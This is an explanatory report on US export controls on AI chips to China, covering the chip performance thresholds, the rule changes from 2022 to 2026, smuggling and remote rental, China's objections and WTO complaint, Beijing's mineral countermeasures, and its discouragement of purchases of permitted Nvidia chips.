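# China's opposition to US AI chip export controls and the black market that keeps chips flowing

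## What the US controls forbid and how they have changed

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has revised the restrictions every year since, mostly to tighten them, but in 2025 and 2026 BIS also made it possible to sell particular chips to China. The Chinese government condemns the controls, but it has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the chips that Washington permits. Smugglers bring restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies rent others in data centres abroad.

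### Why AI takes so many chips

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights. Training and running a model both consist mostly of multiplying the weights by other numbers and adding the results. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands at once. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images on screens, and people in the industry still call them GPUs. The leading designer is the American company Nvidia.

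A single chip is too slow to train a large AI model. Consider a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a size that BIS once used as a threshold for controlling finished models. Nvidia rates its H100, released in 2022, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need about 8,000 years, while 30,000 of them working as one machine would need a little over three months. The chips would have to exchange results constantly, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. The rate at which each chip can read its own memory also matters. The total calculating capacity that a company or country can use is usually called "compute".

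### The American case for the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its reasons most fully in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that rewrote the first controls a year after they appeared. BIS said advanced chips help China develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, partly through supercomputing and partly through AI. The agency worried most about "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. It expected them to improve weapons design and military planning, and it listed drone combat, target recognition, missile guidance and cyber attacks among their uses. It said China's goal was "surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies".

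The same chip can train a chatbot or a targeting system, so it is hard to write a rule that blocks only military use. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces American policy to concern about "military-civil fusion", China's policy of turning commercial advances to military use, and notes that Chinese industrial policy blurs the line between military and civilian organisations. The chip controls therefore apply to all of China, whether or not BIS has identified a military buyer.

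BIS also aims to keep the United States ahead in the technology, which can conflict with its first aim. Sales to China earn money for American chip designers and may keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, but every chip sold adds to China's compute. Much of the back-and-forth since 2025 stems from how officials weigh these effects.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. An older briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*, named only two manufacturers then able to make the leading designs, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung of South Korea. A finished chip could in principle travel from Taiwan to Shenzhen without passing through the United States.

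The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to some goods made abroad. It covers a good that is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Practically every advanced chip plant uses American manufacturing tools, and chip designers rely on American design software, so the condition is easy to meet. In 2020 BIS used the rule against companies making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics group. In October 2022 it added a version that depends on the chip rather than the customer. This version covers non-US chips and computers that meet the performance limits in the American control list, according to Rhodium Group's *Appendix Freeze in Place* (2022). A Taiwanese manufacturer or a Malaysian server dealer can therefore break US law by shipping these products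 between two foreign countries.

### How the rules measure a chip

Those performance limits turn mainly on one number, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. BIS notes that twice the MacTOPS figure will often match the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, which then only has to be multiplied by bit length, the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip handles. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts speeds at different precisions on one scale. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest counts. Data sheets often advertise a doubled speed for "sparse" data, in which the chip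 skips zeros, but the TPP calculation uses the ordinary "dense" figure.

Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives 15,832, which is above the main threshold of 4,800. The same calculation gives the following results for other Nvidia chips, based on their published ratings.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | 4,800 or more? | H100-equivalents |
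|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 | 4,992 | Yes, narrowly | 0.3 |
| H20 (version for China) | 296 | 2,368 | No | 0.15 |
| H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Yes | 1 |
| B200 (newer generation) | 4,500 | 36,000 | Yes | 2.3 |

The last column is in H100-equivalents, a unit that estimates of China's compute rely on. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so 1,000 B200s count as about 2,300 H100-equivalents and 1,000 H20s as about 150. The unit is rough because it leaves out memory. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, though the H200 has more memory and reads it faster. The H20 also reads its memory faster than an H100, which makes it much better at running finished models than the figure of 0.15 suggests. Two estimates are directly comparable only if both analysts converted chips in the same way.

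### From the first controls to the H20

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of the TPP measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 and H100 met both thresholds. In response, Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800, which kept the same processing power but reduced the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS had no grounds to stop them, and Chinese companies bought them legally. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

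A year later BIS conceded that chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to bring a chip under the controls. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could use three smaller chips with a TPP of 1,600 each in place of one with 4,800. Under the new rule, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also falls into the top category if its performance density reaches 5.92. A second, lower category covered weaker data-centre chips, for which exporters could use an exception after notifying BIS and waiting for a 25-day review.

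Nvidia again designed a chip, the H20, to fall just below the limits. The lower category began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, little more than 1% below the first threshold. Its chip measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9, too low for the second.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, with BIS citing public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres outside China. BIS would generally presume approval for those countries. The rule extended the requirement to any company, wherever located, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS would presume denial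 for those companies and for shipments to China itself.

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners faced no licence requirement, most other countries got a limited allocation of computing power, and China, Russia and a few others faced a presumption of denial. The rule also introduced the control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters were due to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the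 rule and would not enforce it. But the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, which confused exporters.

The new administration was at first stricter about China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, which ended sales of a chip that Nvidia had designed to avoid that requirement. But in July the administration signalled that sales could resume, and by August BIS had approved the H20 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service said this arrangement might conflict with the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and with the export control statute, which forbids BIS to charge fees for licences.

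### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. The rule kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, at 15,832 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, is only just under the TPP limit, and the B200 exceeds both limits.

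An applicant has to meet a long set of conditions, of which these matter most:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design a new one to fit the limits.
- Exports to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- Shipments to China and Macau stay within 50% of what the seller has shipped to American customers of the same product. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, reads this as a cap on total TPP.
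- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests a sample from each shipment there before it leaves.
- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers and keeps out military and blacklisted users, including those who would connect remotely.

Because TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, the laboratory test requires them to enter the United States before they can go on to China. On 14 January the White House imposed a 25% tariff on imports of chips in this class, exempting those that stay for American use. Baker McKenzie concludes that the rule and the tariff together carry out the President's revenue-sharing plan. Collecting the money at import presumably also makes it look less like a tax on exports.

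When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the change, its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning of 2023. The H200 has more than three times the processing power at which the control begins and nearly seven times that of the H20, which the same administration had blocked nine months earlier. Officials still feared Chinese military AI and kept military users barred, but they now gave more weight to the commercial position of American companies. Beijing itself has held back purchases of the H200.

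Over the rest of 2026, the US tightened its controls, targeting Chinese companies' activities outside China. On 31 May BIS confirmed that these companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains. Another rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), it requires licences for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, adds licence requirements for five countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion, and at last removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

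### Licensed, rented and smuggled chips

News reports often run together three different ways in which a Chinese company can come to use an American chip.

The first is a permitted sale into China. Since January 2026, this can be an H200 exported from the United States under a licence. It also includes chips that needed no licence when Nvidia sold them, such as the H800 before November 2023 and the H20 before April 2025. Later rules did not make those purchases illegal, and many of the chips are presumably still running.

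Chinese developers can also use chips that never enter China. For example, a Malaysian company might buy H100s lawfully, install them in its own data centre and rent them over the internet to a developer in Beijing. BIS held for years that this kind of remote access is not by itself an export, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The November 2026 rule now requires a licence for the larger arrangements. If the data centre's owner is a subsidiary of a Chinese company, however, it has needed a licence for the chips since November 2023, wherever it operates.

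A smuggled chip is one taken into China without the licence that US law requires. The first sale may have been legal. If a dealer in Singapore buys servers for a declared customer there and then ships them to Shanghai, the shipment to Shanghai breaks US law. Export officials call this diversion. The resale may not be an offence in China.

A chip's model name does not always show whether it entered China legally. BIS still presumes denial for H200s that reach China from a third country, so a Shanghai data centre may hold both licensed and smuggled H200s that only the paperwork would tell apart. BIS has never opened a route for selling the B200 into China, so any B200 running there almost certainly arrived illegally.

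## China's official objections and its countermeasures

The Chinese government objects to the controls themselves, and its officials made their case most fully in 2026, after BIS twice tightened the rules on chips that Chinese companies use abroad. On 4 June, days after BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) was asked about the move. Its spokesperson, He Yongqian, said the United States had repeatedly abused export controls "in the name of national security". She said this had harmed Chinese companies, disrupted the international trade order and destabilised global chip supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). She urged Washington to correct its practices but did not threaten a response.

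MOFCOM was harsher in November. On the 16th, the US Commerce Department announced its rule on large-scale compute rental and on exports to five countries where it sees a risk of diversion. In a statement the next day, quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), MOFCOM repeated its June charges. It also accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and of departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. The same day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called such practices "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026).

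These statements are a few sentences long and cite no treaty article, case or figure. They contain five arguments, some much better than others.

### National security

MOFCOM's main charge, that Washington has "generalized the concept of national security", is a stock phrase. The ministry said much the same in October 2026, when the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). On chips, though, the American record gives the charge some support.

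The Commerce Department said the November rule would stop companies from getting round existing limits on "sensitive American technology" (quoted in Ganglani, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, justified it more broadly, as a way to keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). A lead in AI has both military and commercial value, and Chinese officials say that Washington is protecting the commercial part. The H200 decision helps their case. If Nvidia can sell China a chip far above the threshold, and the US government takes a share of the revenue, the threshold does not mark the point at which a chip becomes too dangerous to sell.

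The chips can still be dangerous even if the threshold is inconsistent. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022) examined thousands of Chinese military purchasing records and found that most of the computer chips the units ordered were American designs. Military-civil fusion also encourages private companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. Chinese officials reply that other countries do the same, and the Pentagon does buy a great deal from commercial AI companies. This is a fair answer to the charge that the policy is sinister, but the US still has the practical problem that nobody outside China can check who uses a chip once it arrives. BIS officers can visit a Chinese buyer only with MOFCOM's cooperation, and a data centre can switch from a bank's work to a weapons laboratory's without moving any hardware.

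China's own law also weakens the argument, because its notion of security is at least as broad as the one China accuses Washington of using. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, exists to protect China's "national security and interests", and "interests" could cover almost anything. Article 48 lets the government take reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls to China's harm, so MOFCOM can restrict exports of a metal in response to US chip controls.

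### Reach into third countries

The Chinese government usually calls American laws that bind people outside the United States "long-arm jurisdiction". The description is accurate, since the foreign direct product rule covers shipments between two foreign countries, and under the November rule a data centre operator in Thailand may need US government permission to serve a customer in Beijing.

American officials defend applying the controls abroad by arguing that a company that uses American tools, designs or chips accepts the conditions attached to them. They also argue that the controls need this reach to work. The Commerce Department cited a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion to China through Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). A control that stopped at the American border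 would be easy to avoid, since most of the chips never cross it. But Washington's need for this power does not show that other countries have to accept it. American allies have also disputed this claim of jurisdiction. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology on a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this violated international law, and Reagan withdrew the measure within months.

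The Chinese government has weakened its case by adopting the same method. In Announcement No. 46 of December 2024, MOFCOM banned most exports of certain minerals to the United States and threatened legal action against anyone in any country who passed the Chinese goods on to American buyers. It went further in October 2025. Under Announcement No. 61, a company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain foreign-made goods if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The announcement also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, a provision that closely copies the US foreign direct product rule. MOFCOM would decide case by case on licences for materials used to make advanced logic and memory chips, or used in AI research with potential military uses.

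Chinese officials present their countermeasures as a response in kind, and copying US controls has worked rather well as a bargaining tactic. But because China uses similar controls itself, its objection is more to who uses them than to the controls.

Chinese decrees issued in 2026 add to the pressure on companies subject to both Chinese and US rules. Decree 835 lets the government put foreign companies on a "Malicious Entities List" for following foreign rules it considers unjustified, and permits lawsuits against them, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). It may apply to conduct outside China. In principle, a Malaysian data centre could be penalised in China for dropping a Chinese customer to comply with the November rule, or in the United States for keeping that customer. So far the Chinese government has used the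 decree only against two European Union investigations, into the security company Nuctech and the online retailer JD.com.

### Trade law and the WTO complaint

In November China's Ministry of Commerce said that the American measures "undermine market rules and the international economic and trade order". China had already taken a legal version of this argument to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where it filed complaint DS615 on 12 December 2022, two months after the first chip controls.

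The complaint rests mainly on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governs trade in goods among WTO members. Article I requires a member to treat exports to every other member alike. Article XI forbids bans and quantitative restrictions on exports, including those imposed through licences. The chip controls appear to break both articles, because an exporter could send an H100 to Japan freely but needed a licence for China, which BIS would refuse by default. The outcome depends on whether the United States can rely on an exception.

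Article XXI is the exception for security. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action falls under one of three headings:

- It relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
- The member takes it in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

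Successive American governments have read the words "it considers" in the WTO's security exception as covering the whole clause, so that no panel can review a member's decision to invoke it. WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that a member has wide discretion over what is necessary, but that the panel decides whether an emergency exists. On 9 December 2022, three days before China filed its complaint, other panels applied this reading to American tariffs on steel and aluminium and found no emergency that could justify them. Later that month another panel rejected the American defence of a rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong, finding that relations between the two sides had not broken down badly enough to count as an emergency.

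Those rulings would make it hard for the United States to defend chip controls as a response to an emergency. The heading on military supply suits its case better. AI chips have military uses, the Chinese armed forces have bought American chips, and military-civil fusion supports the argument that sales to civilian buyers supply the military "indirectly". But most AI chips in China are used for civilian work, and a panel might not accept that a ban covering every buyer in the country is about supplying its military. No panel has had to decide how far the heading extends to a general-purpose technology, and either side could win on that question.

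China's WTO complaint about the export controls has not led to a ruling because it never moved past consultations, the first stage of a case. The United States agreed to consult but maintained that the WTO cannot review or resolve national security issues. China could have requested a panel after 60 days, but as of 2025 it had not done so.

A WTO victory would have done little for China. The losing side can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of its members. An appeal therefore leaves a ruling without legal force indefinitely. The United States appealed the steel rulings in January 2023, with this effect.

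China may also have its own reasons not to press DS615. It lost WTO cases over export restrictions on raw materials in 2012 and on rare earths in 2014, partly under the same Article XI. It defended those restrictions mainly as conservation measures, but it justifies its current mineral controls on national security grounds. Other countries could therefore use a narrow reading of Article XXI in DS615 to challenge those controls. This may have influenced Chinese officials, but that is a guess, though they were probably aware of the risk.

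### Supply chains

In every 2026 statement, China accuses the United States of disrupting global supply chains. The controls do force companies to redesign products, check customers and reroute shipments, and licences for five more countries add to that work. The controls also cut Chinese developers off from the hardware they had based their plans on.

China's own export controls, however, have done more than the American ones to disrupt supply chains in the ordinary sense. An AI chip is a finished product, and when Nvidia cannot sell one in China it can usually find another customer. A rare-earth magnet is a small part, but a factory cannot complete a car without it. When MOFCOM began to require licences for several rare earths in April 2025, the shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, as Ganglani recounts. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week that May.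 Even so, the American controls have probably done more lasting harm to China's AI industry.

### What the two presidents agreed

MOFCOM's remaining argument is that the November rule departs from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state". The phrase refers to the trade truce that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and to their meetings since.

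The published terms contain no American promise to leave AI chip controls alone. Trump agreed to lower tariffs, and China agreed to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, to buy soybeans again and to pause its latest rare-earth controls. The United States did make one concession on export controls, suspending for a year a rule that BIS had issued a month earlier. The rule applied the restrictions of the Entity List, which names organisations to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence, to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Trump told reporters after the meeting that he and Xi had discussed chips, but not Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200.

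Chinese commentary treated the question as open long after Busan. In September 2026 MOFCOM announced ten outcomes from a further round of talks, including tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports and arrangements for a dialogue on AI. *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026), the state-run paper's report, cited observers who listed export controls and advanced chips among the "structural tensions" the two sides still had to address. It is difficult to see how the United States could have broken an agreement on chips in November if the two governments had yet to reach one in September.

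MOFCOM has a weaker but more persuasive version of the argument. The truce was meant to pause an escalating exchange of export controls, and Washington issued a major new one three days before the presidents were due to meet. The Commerce Department answers that the rule only protects existing restrictions from circumvention. That is not quite right for Chinese companies that rented chips, because they lost something they had been allowed to do. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that until November US rules let them pay for hourly use of top Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere.

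The ministry also invokes the leaders' consensus in so many disputes that the phrase has lost much of its meaning. In 2026 it said that American telecommunications rules, forced-labour listings and export controls all violated the consensus, and it asked Washington to honour it when objecting to the ban on Chinese AI products in government.

### How a mineral licence becomes pressure

American companies do not depend on Chinese AI chips, so the Chinese government cannot retaliate in kind and has mostly restricted mineral exports instead. Gallium goes into radar and high-frequency radio chips, germanium into infrared lenses and optical fibre, and antimony into ammunition and flame retardants. Several of the 17 rare earth metals go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and factory machinery. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural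 graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

China's advantage in these minerals is in processing, which other countries gave up because it was dirty or unprofitable. The minerals themselves are not especially rare, but a new refinery takes years to build, and until one opens, foreign manufacturers have few other suppliers.

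MOFCOM can restrict mineral exports through licensing and rarely needs to ban them outright. A Chinese exporter of a mineral on the control list has to apply for a licence and say who the buyer is and what the buyer will make. The ministry then has 45 working days to decide, and it can ask for more documents. Meanwhile, the foreign factory uses up its stock. MOFCOM can approve one country's orders and leave another's waiting, and it can speed up or slow down approvals without announcing the change. It also learns from the applications which foreign companies need which material, and how much. Most of the pressure on Washington comes from those companies, when carmakers and arms manufacturers tell the government that they are about to run out.

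The main steps since 2023, with the American moves they followed, were these.

| In force from | Chinese measure | American move shortly before | Suspended after Busan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | First chip controls, then allied limits on chipmaking equipment | No |
| December 2023 | Licences for more types of graphite | Chip rule of October 2023 | No |
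| September 2024 | Licences for antimony | No single measure | No |
| December 2024 | Ban on most gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States; ban on dual-use goods for its military | New chip controls a day earlier | Yes, except the military ban |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | Trump's tariffs two days earlier | No |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, including some foreign-made goods | Extension of the Entity List | Yes |

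Only some of China's countermeasures responded to chip controls, most clearly the one in December 2024. The April 2025 licensing requirements did the most damage. Ganglani describes them as retaliation in an account that begins with American chip restrictions, but the timing suggests that they were a response to tariffs.

Minerals restricted by MOFCOM have also reached the United States through other countries, much as Nvidia's chips have reached China. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, which mine very little antimony, had jumped after the Chinese ban. Each restriction also encourages other countries to do without Chinese supply. That same month, the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

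The Chinese government has also pressured American chip companies more directly. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the memory maker Micron, and in December 2024 it opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia. It has discouraged Chinese companies from buying some American AI chips, though not only in retaliation.

### What Busan suspended

After the Busan meeting, MOFCOM suspended its October 2025 controls for a year, including the rule on foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths. It also suspended until 27 November 2026 the part of Announcement No. 46 that barred the sale of most gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and required stricter checks on graphite. The White House said China also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies.

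China suspended the wider ban but did not repeal it, so it could restore the ban by letting the suspension run out. The licence requirements for individual minerals stayed in place, so MOFCOM still saw each order and could delay it. The ban on dual-use exports to American military users also remained in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

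The truce was to expire on 10 November 2026. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments would extend it to 10 January 2027 while they explored a larger deal, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

### The August 2026 package

On 5 August 2026, during the truce, the Chinese government announced a broad set of countermeasures. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) lists them:

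- tighter controls on exports to the United States of dual-use goods related to drones and their main components
- a suspension of the follow-up factory inspections that American certification companies carried out on behalf of Chinese ones
- the addition of American compliance-testing companies to China's countermeasure list
- a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers
- the addition of six American organisations to the same countermeasure list

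The dispute behind these measures was not about AI chips. MOFCOM blamed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, for restricting Chinese telecommunications operators, testing laboratories, drones, routers, submarine cables, robots and power inverters. MOFCOM also objected to the Department of Homeland Security's decision on 31 July to add more than 40 Chinese organisations to a list of those it links to forced labour in Xinjiang. The listing came one day after the two sides' trade negotiators had spoken by video.

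The package is still useful evidence of how the Chinese government retaliates when it decides to. The government acted within five days of the listings. Several of its measures closely matched the American ones, targeting drones and testing companies in response to US measures on drones and testing laboratories. The package included no measures on gallium or rare earths. MOFCOM called the response "overall restrained", as translated in China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026), and said this reflected its wish to keep trade relations stable. That description seems reasonable, given what China could have done with magnets.

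### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. It was their third meeting of the year, and the November chip rule took effect the same day. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that both leaders spoke warmly but that their disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that it was easier to show results on farm trade than on AI and semiconductor export controls.

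The two sides promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI and drug control. Their first accounts gave no start date even for the tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's goods, according to China Money Network. Xi said they should manage disagreements they could not resolve at once to keep them from escalating. Trump seemed to distinguish between the most advanced chips, which China would not get, and less advanced American products, which it could keep buying. That is roughly existing American policy, so Chinese officials gained no new concession on chips, though it may have reassured them that he did not want to tighten the policy.

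Chinese observers did not expect much more. Zhu Feng, dean of the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, called the meeting the friendliest of the year but said summits would not change America's choice to compete with China.

### The response to the November rule

By early December 2026 China had not carried out the countermeasures that MOFCOM threatened on 17 November. It had an obvious opportunity on 27 November, when the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end. Letting the suspension lapse would have restored the ban without a new decision to announce. Instead, on 24 November MOFCOM extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

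Zhou Mi, a researcher at MOFCOM's research academy, told The Straits Times that China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, and that it could still act later. He said the response would depend on how far American actions hurt Chinese companies. Nobody can know that until BIS begins to enforce the rule, so China loses little by waiting. Xi also has a domestic reason to avoid a new trade war, because he is preparing for the Communist Party's 2027 leadership congress.

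Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's best-known critic of the controls, may also have been a factor. He had resigned over a scandal shortly before the rule came out, and Trump then lobbied for his return. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, thought this reassured the Chinese government that Trump still believed in selling technology to China. He thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang came back, and that only the early announcement might have been a signal to Trump. There is no evidence that the events were connected. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University rejected the idea that China was rewarding Huang's return, and thought it was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further".

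Two other Chinese measures were probably not responses to the American chip rule. China proposed export controls on its own advanced chip designs in October, before the American rule. On 30 November it announced controls on exports of legged robots, which take effect on 29 December. China Money Network mentions the robot controls alongside an American warning about the new Chinese decrees, but does not tie them to chips. The FCC's restrictions on Chinese robots are a more likely cause. MOFCOM answered the American warning on 1 December by again complaining of export controls and calling its own decrees "defensive in nature", according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). It announced no measure against the chip rule.

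The new suspension lasts two months, while the last one lasted a year. It ends 17 days after the truce does, which would give MOFCOM time to see whether the truce survives before it decides on the minerals. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. An American investigation into Chinese overcapacity may bring new tariffs around the end of the year, and a new Congress, in which Democrats want stricter chip controls, takes office in January. If the talks fail, China can bring back both the October 2025 rare-earth controls and the minerals ban by letting the suspensions expire.

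## Why Beijing limits purchases of chips it is allowed to buy

Chinese technology companies mostly want Nvidia's chips, but since mid-2025 Chinese regulators have told them not to buy three products that the American controls allow: the H20, the RTX Pro 6000D and the H200. Chinese officials have also protested against the controls, because the government wants to decide for itself which American chips China may have rather than let Washington decide.

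Chinese regulators rarely publish orders limiting chip purchases. They prefer to summon or phone executives, which lets them soften or deny an instruction later. Most accounts of the restrictions therefore come from journalists citing anonymous sources.

### The H20 and the backdoor dispute

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that Washington would let it sell the H20 again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, summoned the company to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the chip, meaning hidden ways to access it or control it from outside. The CAC pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It did not claim to have found a backdoor.

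That May, Senator Tom Cotton had indeed introduced a bill to require controlled chips to verify their location, so that officials could catch smugglers. One method is to time a chip's replies to a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. A check like this would not let anyone read a customer's data or switch the chip off, though Chinese officials could reasonably wonder what else Congress might require later.

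Nvidia denied the charge at once. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and argued that hackers would exploit any such feature. The CAC does not appear to have published evidence for the charge. Nvidia also has a good reason not to build a backdoor, since it would lose customers everywhere if anyone found one. But the denial was unlikely to settle the matter, because an outside laboratory could hardly prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden functions.

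In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work. According to the Financial Times, one motive was that some Chinese officials felt insulted by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had said on television that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

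The guidance seems to have worked. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the American ban of April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter from August to October, and attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and Chinese competition.

### The RTX Pro 6000D

Nvidia also offered Chinese customers the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker card adapted from a workstation design. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the card and cancel their orders. Officials had first asked Chinese chip designers, including Huawei and Cambricon, how their products compared with the chips Nvidia could still sell in China, and concluded that the domestic chips had caught up.

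Chinese companies may not have needed much persuading to avoid the card. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, reports that they had avoided it because it cost too much for its performance. Nvidia has since discontinued it, and its price in China has doubled.

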